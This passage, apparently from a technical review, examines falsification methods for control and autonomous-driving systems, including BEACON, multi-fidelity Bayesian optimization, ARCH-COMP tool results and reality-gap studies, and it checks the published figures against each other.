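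Each round requires more computation because two simulators run during training, but the method overtook the baseline within 50 to 80 minutes, before training ended. On two new scenarios, starting from the learned settings produced 50% to 100% more failures than starting from scratch.

Schlichting and colleagues acknowledged that independence might be an oversimplification. For example, in the learned settings for two of the three time limits, the program turned off bloom, a glare effect, but still chose a level for it. At all three limits, it also cut the update rate from 10 to 2 per second. A car at 50 km/h moves almost 7 metres between updates at that rate, so settings that suit these scenarios might miss failures that depend on split-second timing. Still, the time limit gives the program a reason to prefer a fast simulator, which the joint optimization formula did not.

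### BEACON's moving search zone

In March 2024 Baheri returned to a single simulator. BEACON, which he developed with Joshua Yancosek, tries to save simulations by narrowing the region that Bayesian optimization has to search. It borrows from CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, a search method that needs no statistical model of the function. CMA-ES draws a batch of points from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates them all and keeps the best. It then moves the centre **m** of the distribution to their weighted average and updates the covariance matrix *C*, which describes the distribution's width and direction. In simplified form:

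$$\mathbf{m}' = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{e}_i, \qquad C' = (1-c)\,C + c\sum_i w_i\,(\mathbf{e}_i-\mathbf{m})(\mathbf{e}_i-\mathbf{m})^T$$

The weights *w* add up to 1, and *c* sets how quickly the new shape replaces the old one. Suppose there is one parameter, the centre is at 5, and the best three points are at 6, 7 and 8 with equal weights, so the centre moves to 7. The average squared distance of those points is 4.7 from the old centre and 0.7 from the new one. Because the formula uses the old centre, the distribution stays wide in the direction that brought improvement.

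BEACON runs Bayesian optimization inside a small zone, using a Gaussian process to choose which points to simulate, whereas CMA-ES has to simulate every point it draws. The mean and spread of the best points then determine the next zone. If the search stagnates, BEACON jumps to another part of the space. TuRBO, the trust-region method that Ramezani and colleagues tested, also keeps its model local.

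Yancosek and Baheri also used a wider range of signal temporal logic than the cart-pole study, including "eventually" and "until". Their robustness rules are:

$$\rho(\text{eventually } \varphi) = \max_t\,\rho(\varphi,t)$$

$$\rho(\varphi \text{ until } \psi) = \max_t\,\min\Big(\rho(\psi,t),\ \min_{t'\le t}\rho(\varphi,t')\Big)$$

The score for "eventually" is the highest margin in the run, since one success is enough. "Until" requires a moment when ψ holds and φ has held up to and including then. Each moment's score is the lower of ψ's current margin and φ's lowest margin so far, and the run gets the highest of these scores. Suppose that at three successive moments φ has margins of 5, 2 and −1, and ψ has margins of −4, 1 and 3. The scores are −4, 1 and −1, the last being negative because φ has failed by then, even though ψ's margin is at its highest. The run therefore satisfies the requirement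 with a margin of 1.

### High violation rates on easy requirements

Yancosek and Baheri compared BEACON with plain Bayesian optimization on five benchmarks, with 150 tests at each simulation budget. They reported the violation rate, the share of simulated runs that broke the specification. On automatic transmission, a model of a car's gear changes, BEACON averaged 74.8% and plain Bayesian optimization 73.8%, but plain Bayesian optimization's best result was higher, 85.7% against 76.5%. If the 100-run budget is excluded, plain Bayesian optimization has the higher average on both automatic transmission and mountain car. BEACON has clearer leads on an F-16 aircraft model and a neural-network controller.

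On four of the five benchmarks, most runs violated the specification. This could be because the search is good at finding failures or because failures are nearly everywhere. A random-search baseline would help distinguish these explanations, but Yancosek and Baheri didn't include one. Some of the test conditions suggest that failures are easy to find. One engine-speed limit is 1,400 revolutions per minute, not far above a typical car's idling speed. The F-16 starts in a vertical dive or slightly past it, with its nose between 90 and 97 degrees below the horizon, so whether it crashes may depend more on its starting height than on its controller.

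The violation rate also favours repetition, which suits a method built around small zones. A search that finds one failing zone and stays there can score close to 100% without discovering a second kind of failure, while a search that explores elsewhere lowers its rate with every safe run. When failures are rare, an engineer mostly wants to know how many runs it takes to find the first one, and a rate of 74.8% on an easy requirement gives little indication of that.

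### How the ARCH competition scores falsification tools

The yearly ARCH competition for tools that test and verify control systems directly measures the search for a first failure. Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024) write in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* that the parameters of its transmission requirements were chosen to be "somewhat difficult". The engine-speed limit is 4,750 revolutions per minute. In the F-16 benchmark, the aircraft starts with its nose 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon.

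*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules and results of the latest round, which had eight tools. Each tool gets ten attempts at a requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organizers count the successful attempts and report the mean and median number of simulations those attempts took. Where their software supports the benchmark, they also rerun the submitted inputs to check that the failures are real. The report includes uniform random testing for comparison.

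The table gives results on four transmission requirements, with the average number of simulations in brackets. ConBO-LS and Part-X both use Gaussian processes, and Part-X fits separate ones to different parts of the search space. GLLMPro uses a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to propose inputs.

| Requirement | Random testing | ConBO-LS | Part-X | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 (1,131.7) | 10 of 10 (30.5) | 10 of 10 (1) |
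| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 of 10 (18.8) | 10 of 10 (13.7) | 10 of 10 (6.5) | 10 of 10 (1) |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10 of 10 (20.5) | 10 of 10 (10.1) | 10 of 10 (13.3) | 10 of 10 (36.4) |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10 of 10 (47.9) | 10 of 10 (37.4) | 10 of 10 (85.0) | 10 of 10 (161) |

The methods differed most on the speed requirement. Random testing found no violation in 15,000 simulations. Part-X found one in about 30 runs, even though it estimated that at most 0.06% of the input space fails, and GPT-5 found one in a single run. The prompt included the signals' names, so GPT-5 could infer that full throttle and no brake would break a speed limit. It had no such advantage with the gear requirements, where random testing was faster.

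On the other three requirements, ConBO-LS averaged fewer than 100 simulations. Its first 100 simulations sample the search space before it uses its model to select tests, so these averages mostly reflect the initial sampling. Even requirements that random testing breaks only once in 20 to 50 runs are too easy to show much about its Bayesian optimization.

The competition's averages leave out failed attempts, so they have to be read alongside the number of successes. On one synthetic benchmark, for example, random testing succeeded once in ten attempts, after 8 simulations, which makes its average 8. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner, because no tool had a definitive advantage over all the others.

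## Measured costs and driving tests, September 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, six months after BEACON, Baheri's group returned to combining simulators. Shahrooei and colleagues added a third simulator of intermediate accuracy and three driving tasks. They also measured the simulators' relative costs instead of setting them by hand, as they had in 2022. The program still chose the test and simulator that offered the most information per unit of cost.

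### What the measured cost includes

The new cost ratio between two simulators is the ratio of their running times *t*, multiplied by the similarity *s* of their trajectories:

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{high}}}{\lambda_{\text{low}}} = \frac{t_{\text{high}}}{t_{\text{low}}} \times s$$

Shahrooei and colleagues averaged both quantities over ten runs. They used cosine similarity, which treats each trajectory as a list of numbers and equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. If the low-fidelity simulator is 10 times as fast and the similarity is 0.8, the ratio is 8, so a low-fidelity run counts as an eighth of a high-fidelity run although it takes only a tenth of the time.

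This "cost" mixes time with accuracy, so halving it doesn't necessarily halve the computing time. It also penalizes an inaccurate simulator twice, because the information score already falls when two simulators are only weakly linked in the statistical model.

The similarity term may hardly matter for driving. Suppose two cars are 100 and 105 metres along a road in one simulator, while both are at 100 metres in the other. The cars are five metres apart in the first simulator and have collided in the second, yet the cosine similarity between the two pairs of positions is 0.9997.

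The running times are harder to explain. Since *s* can't exceed 1, the low-fidelity roundabout simulator, with a cost ratio of 27.2, must have run at least 27 times as fast as the high-fidelity one. But the listed settings differ only in how the other drivers behave, such as how politely they change lanes, and this should barely affect the computation per step. Perhaps the runs ended at different times, for example because of collisions. The ratio would then partly measure how long the car drove before a run ended, and it would change with the controller. On cart-pole, the difference in maximum run length explains only a factor of 3 in the ratio of 20.81.

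### Five tasks and two new baselines

All five tasks run in Gym, a toolkit of lightweight simulated environments for reinforcement learning. The low-fidelity cart-pole is Gym's standard version, and the high-fidelity one pushes the cart twice as hard. In lunar lander, the high-fidelity simulator adds wind and turbulence.

In the driving tasks, a controller trained by deep Q-learning, another reinforcement learning algorithm, changes lanes and adjusts the car's speed. On the highway, the tester sets nine parameters, which are the gaps to the four nearest cars and the starting speeds of all five cars. The controlled car must stay more than 0.5 metres from the vehicles ahead and behind in its lane. In the merge task, where traffic joins from a ramp, the limit is 5 metres. In the roundabout, the tester varies the vehicle length and the neighbours' starting positions.

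Besides standard Bayesian optimization, the comparison included TuRBO-1 and πBO, two of the variants that Ramezani and colleagues had tried, both using only the high-fidelity simulator. TuRBO-1 is the version of TuRBO with a single trust region. πBO again started from the prior belief that failures lie near the edges of the parameter ranges, whose influence shrinks each round.

With the chosen setting, the prior's influence fades quickly. A location with ten times the prior probability of another gets a fivefold advantage in round 1 but only a 17% advantage in round 10. πBO was therefore close to ordinary Bayesian optimization for most of the 200 rounds.

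The table shows the results over 750 tests per task. Each reduction is in the cost of finding one real counterexample, relative to standard Bayesian optimization on the high-fidelity simulator. The two merge reductions are in the reverse of the published order.

| Task | Cost ratio, high to middle | Cost ratio, high to low | High-fidelity runs, two simulators | High-fidelity runs, three simulators | Cost reduction, two simulators | Cost reduction, three simulators |
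|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2.71 | 20.81 | 23.3% | 23% | 32.4% (order uncertain) | 49.5% (order uncertain) |
| Lunar lander | 2.02 | 4.53 | 27.2% | 29.3% | 65% | 69% |
| Highway | 3.75 | 14.5 | 10.6% | 8.6% | 26% | 18% |
| Merge | 1.2 | 2.6 | 8.3% | 50% | 58% | 2.7% |
| Roundabout | 4.6 | 27.2 | 12.6% | 14% | 70% | 61% |

Shahrooei and colleagues attribute the 58% reduction on merge to the three-simulator version, but their other numbers rule this out. That version made 50% of its runs on the high-fidelity simulator, 31.1% on the middle one and 18.9% on the low one. Its average run therefore cost

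$$0.5 + \frac{0.311}{1.2} + \frac{0.189}{2.6} \approx 0.83$$

of a high-fidelity run. Standard Bayesian optimization found more real counterexamples in the same number of runs, so the reduction could be at most 17%. The 58% must belong to the two-simulator version, whose average run cost 0.44. Even there it is slightly too high, since the same reasoning gives a maximum of 56%.

It is less clear whether the two cart-pole figures are in the right order. Shahrooei and colleagues write in their discussion that the middle simulator brought the cost per counterexample closer to that of high-fidelity testing, which suggests that the figures should be swapped. But they also report that the three-simulator version found more real counterexamples than the two-simulator one. That fits the published order better, because swapping the figures would imply that the two versions found almost equal numbers.

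### Fewer counterexamples, at a lower cost

In every task except lunar lander, standard Bayesian optimization on the high-fidelity simulator found more real counterexamples in 200 runs than either multi-fidelity version. In the highway task, the two-simulator version must have found only roughly 23% as many as standard Bayesian optimization, because its average run cost 0.17 of a high-fidelity run but its cost per counterexample was only 26% lower.

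TuRBO-1 found the most counterexamples on cart-pole, highway and merge, and πBO found the most on lunar lander. The multi-fidelity versions still had a lower cost per counterexample than either variant, except on the highway, where TuRBO-1 had a lower cost than the three-simulator version. Shahrooei and colleagues attribute this exception mainly to TuRBO-1's strength in searches with many parameters.

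They also measured reliability, the share of reported counterexamples confirmed in the high-fidelity simulator. Compared with Bayesian optimization on the lower-fidelity simulators alone, the multi-fidelity versions raised reliability by about 26% on cart-pole, 30% on lunar lander and 12% on the highway. The gains on merge and roundabout were larger.

Some improvement is automatic, because any counterexample found in the high-fidelity simulator is real by definition. In the first three tasks, the gains are close to the share of runs that the two-simulator version made in the high-fidelity simulator (23.3%, 27.2% and 10.6%). Merge and roundabout don't follow this pattern, so in those tasks the method may also have chosen better low-fidelity tests.

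Adding the middle simulator had mixed effects. The model links each simulator only to the one directly below it:

$$\rho_{\text{high}} = \eta_2\,\rho_{\text{mid}} + g_2, \qquad \rho_{\text{mid}} = \eta_1\,\rho_{\text{low}} + g_1$$

Low-fidelity results therefore affect the high-fidelity prediction only through the middle simulator. If both constants are 0.9 and every result has a prior variance of 1, a noiseless middle-fidelity run removes 81% of the variance in the high-fidelity result at the same setting, and a noiseless low-fidelity run removes 66%. On merge, the middle simulator cost almost as much as the high-fidelity one, and adding it raised the share of high-fidelity runs from 8.3% to 50%.

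### The cost of rechecking

An engineer needs a high-fidelity run to confirm a counterexample found in a low-fidelity simulator. In the two-simulator cart-pole search, about 47 of the 200 runs used the high-fidelity simulator and 153 used the low-fidelity one. If 20.81 low-fidelity runs count as one high-fidelity run, the search was equivalent to about 54 high-fidelity runs, compared with 200 for standard Bayesian optimization. If every low-fidelity run produced a counterexample, rechecking them all would add 153 high-fidelity runs, for a total of about 207.

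Far fewer rechecks would erase the reported saving. If the cost per real counterexample fell by 32.4%, the two-simulator search must have found about 40% as many real counterexamples as standard Bayesian optimization. Finding that many by the standard method would have taken 80 high-fidelity runs. The two-simulator search had already used 54, so 26 rechecks would cancel the saving. If the cost fell by 49.5% instead, 53 rechecks would cancel it.

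Shahrooei and colleagues rechecked the low-fidelity counterexamples but don't state whether their costs include those runs. The merge result suggests that the costs exclude them, because its 58% reduction is already slightly more than the published run shares allow, and including the rechecks would make the discrepancy larger.

Rechecking matters less when failures are rare. Suppose a low-fidelity run takes a twentieth of the compute of a high-fidelity run, 60% of its counterexamples are real, and both simulators produce failures equally often. If half of all runs fail, a direct search needs two high-fidelity runs per counterexample. Two low-fidelity runs and a recheck take as much compute as 1.1 high-fidelity runs, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.83 per real counterexample, a saving of only 8%. If one run in 20 fails, the direct search needs 20 high-fidelity runs and the low-fidelity route needs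 the equivalent of 3.33, a saving of 83%. An engineer who wants only one real failure can stop rechecking as soon as a failure is confirmed.

### Limits of the method

Shahrooei and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the cost estimates can make the search less efficient. They also write that a linear link between simulators may be too simple, and that robustness values are not continuous. In the highway task, for example, only vehicles in the same lane affect this value, so it can jump when a car changes lanes. Nonlinear versions of the model exist, but many assume noiseless results and need low-fidelity results even when making predictions.

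The tester also has to find a low-fidelity simulator accurate enough to guide the search. Shahrooei and colleagues built theirs from their own knowledge of each task. For future work, they proposed an algorithm that would correct poor cost estimates during the search, and a way to connect simulators that take different inputs.

### Whether failures carry over

The reliability figures measure agreement with another lightweight simulator. The high-fidelity highway simulator has 25 cars, compared with 23 in the low-fidelity one, and updates somewhat more often. It moves the controlled car with a kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front wheel and one rear wheel. Sorokin and colleagues used the same type of model in a low-fidelity simulator. Their high-fidelity simulator, CARLA, modeled laser sensing and the physics of the vehicle's body.

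They ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and compared the results. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a full driving system, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. But most of the matches were safe runs, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators.

Only 6.5% of the low-fidelity failures were real for Autoware Mini, and 9.3% for FrenetiX. At 6.5%, an engineer would need about 15 rechecks to confirm one failure. By these percentages, false alarms outnumbered missed failures, but Sorokin and colleagues write that misses were more common, so either the percentages or that statement is probably wrong. The low-fidelity simulator did miss some failures. When they reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in it during the search, 20% of the emergency-braking cases and 16% of the FrenetiX cases failed in the high-fidelity simulator.

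Malayjerdi, Kaljavesi and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-based Validation for Autonomous Vehicles with Different Fidelity Levels*, similarly found in 15,000 simulations of an autonomous shuttle that low-fidelity runs missed errors that appeared in more realistic ones. Even a recheck in the same simulator may be inconclusive, because repeated runs of one test can end differently, as Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) point out in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*.

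Physical tests show that simulation can overstate or understate how often a driving system fails. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a small car with its simulated copy on an indoor track with obstacles. On the harder layout, a neural network that steered directly from camera images left the track in all five simulated runs but completed all five real ones. A system with separate perception, planning and control modules completed all eight simulated runs but failed four of eight real ones.

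The modular system completed all eight real runs when given exact obstacle positions, so its earlier failures came from perception. In mixed-reality tests, the real car drove while software inserted virtual objects into its sensor data. On this layout, both systems failed as often in mixed reality as in the real tests. These are small samples from a toy-sized car, but they show that a simulator with perfect perception can miss real failures.

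In the 2024 highway task, the low- and middle-fidelity simulators have noisy sensors, but the high-fidelity one does not. If noise causes a crash in the low-fidelity simulator that doesn't recur in the high-fidelity one, the reliability measure counts it as a false counterexample. Real cars also have noisy sensors, so some of the rejected counterexamples might be worth investigating.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on differences between simulated and real driving in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). Only 61 of the studies reported more than one type of measurement, such as sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion or safety outcomes. They caution that making a simulator more realistic in one respect doesn't show that its test verdicts match those of physical tests.

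### Later multi-fidelity tests

The 2024 study appears to be Baheri's latest on multi-fidelity falsification, but other groups have developed similar methods. In June 2026, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues presented MFBO-Drive in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. The method varies the frame rate of one driving simulator, MetaDrive, between 10 and 60 frames per second. Running time is proportional to the frame rate, so a simulation at 60 frames per second takes six times as long as one at 10.

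MFBO-Drive first picks a promising scenario using the scores predicted at 60 frames per second. It then runs that scenario at the lowest frame rate whose predicted score is close enough to the 60-frame prediction. A separate setting keeps at least 10% of runs at 60 frames per second, because the standard approach had relied too heavily on low-fidelity results early in the search.

Each scenario consists of 461 numbers, and a Gaussian process predicted the scores less accurately than guessing the average would have. Osikowicz and colleagues replaced it with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and this explained 83% of the variation. Baheri's group had at most nine parameters per task, so their results give little evidence of how their Gaussian process would handle scenarios this detailed.

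Over the whole search, MFBO-Drive was 16.8% more cost-effective than Bayesian optimization at 60 frames per second. It was clearly ahead after a sixth of the budget, but the two methods did not differ significantly by the end. Beard and Baheri had seen the same pattern in their grid world.

The 2024 highway, merge and roundabout tests used multi-fidelity optimization to generate driving scenarios, but Osikowicz and colleagues later write that no existing study had done so, and they don't cite Baheri's work. Sorokin and colleagues discuss MFBO-Drive among related methods but don't mention Baheri's.

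Sorokin and colleagues compared their trained classifier with a random choice of simulator. On FrenetiX, the classifier averaged 44 real failures per search, 22% more than random choice, which must therefore have averaged about 36. High-fidelity testing alone averaged 16, so most of the improvement came from mixing the two simulators. The 2024 study by Shahrooei and colleagues has no similar comparison, so it is unclear how much their selection rule contributes to their savings.

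The possible savings also depend on how much faster the simplified simulator is than the full one. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) describes a drone model that keeps only the behaviour relevant to one safety requirement. A run takes less than half a second, compared with over 24 seconds in full simulation. This speedup of about 48 times is far larger than the one in the driving tests by Sorokin and colleagues.

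Neither Baheri's group nor the later driving studies used a physical vehicle as the highest level of fidelity. Work on controller tuning has done so. For example, *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2025) combines simulation with vehicle experiments. Doing the same in falsification would mean confirming each counterexample on the vehicle, where each recheck would cost much more and could cause damage.
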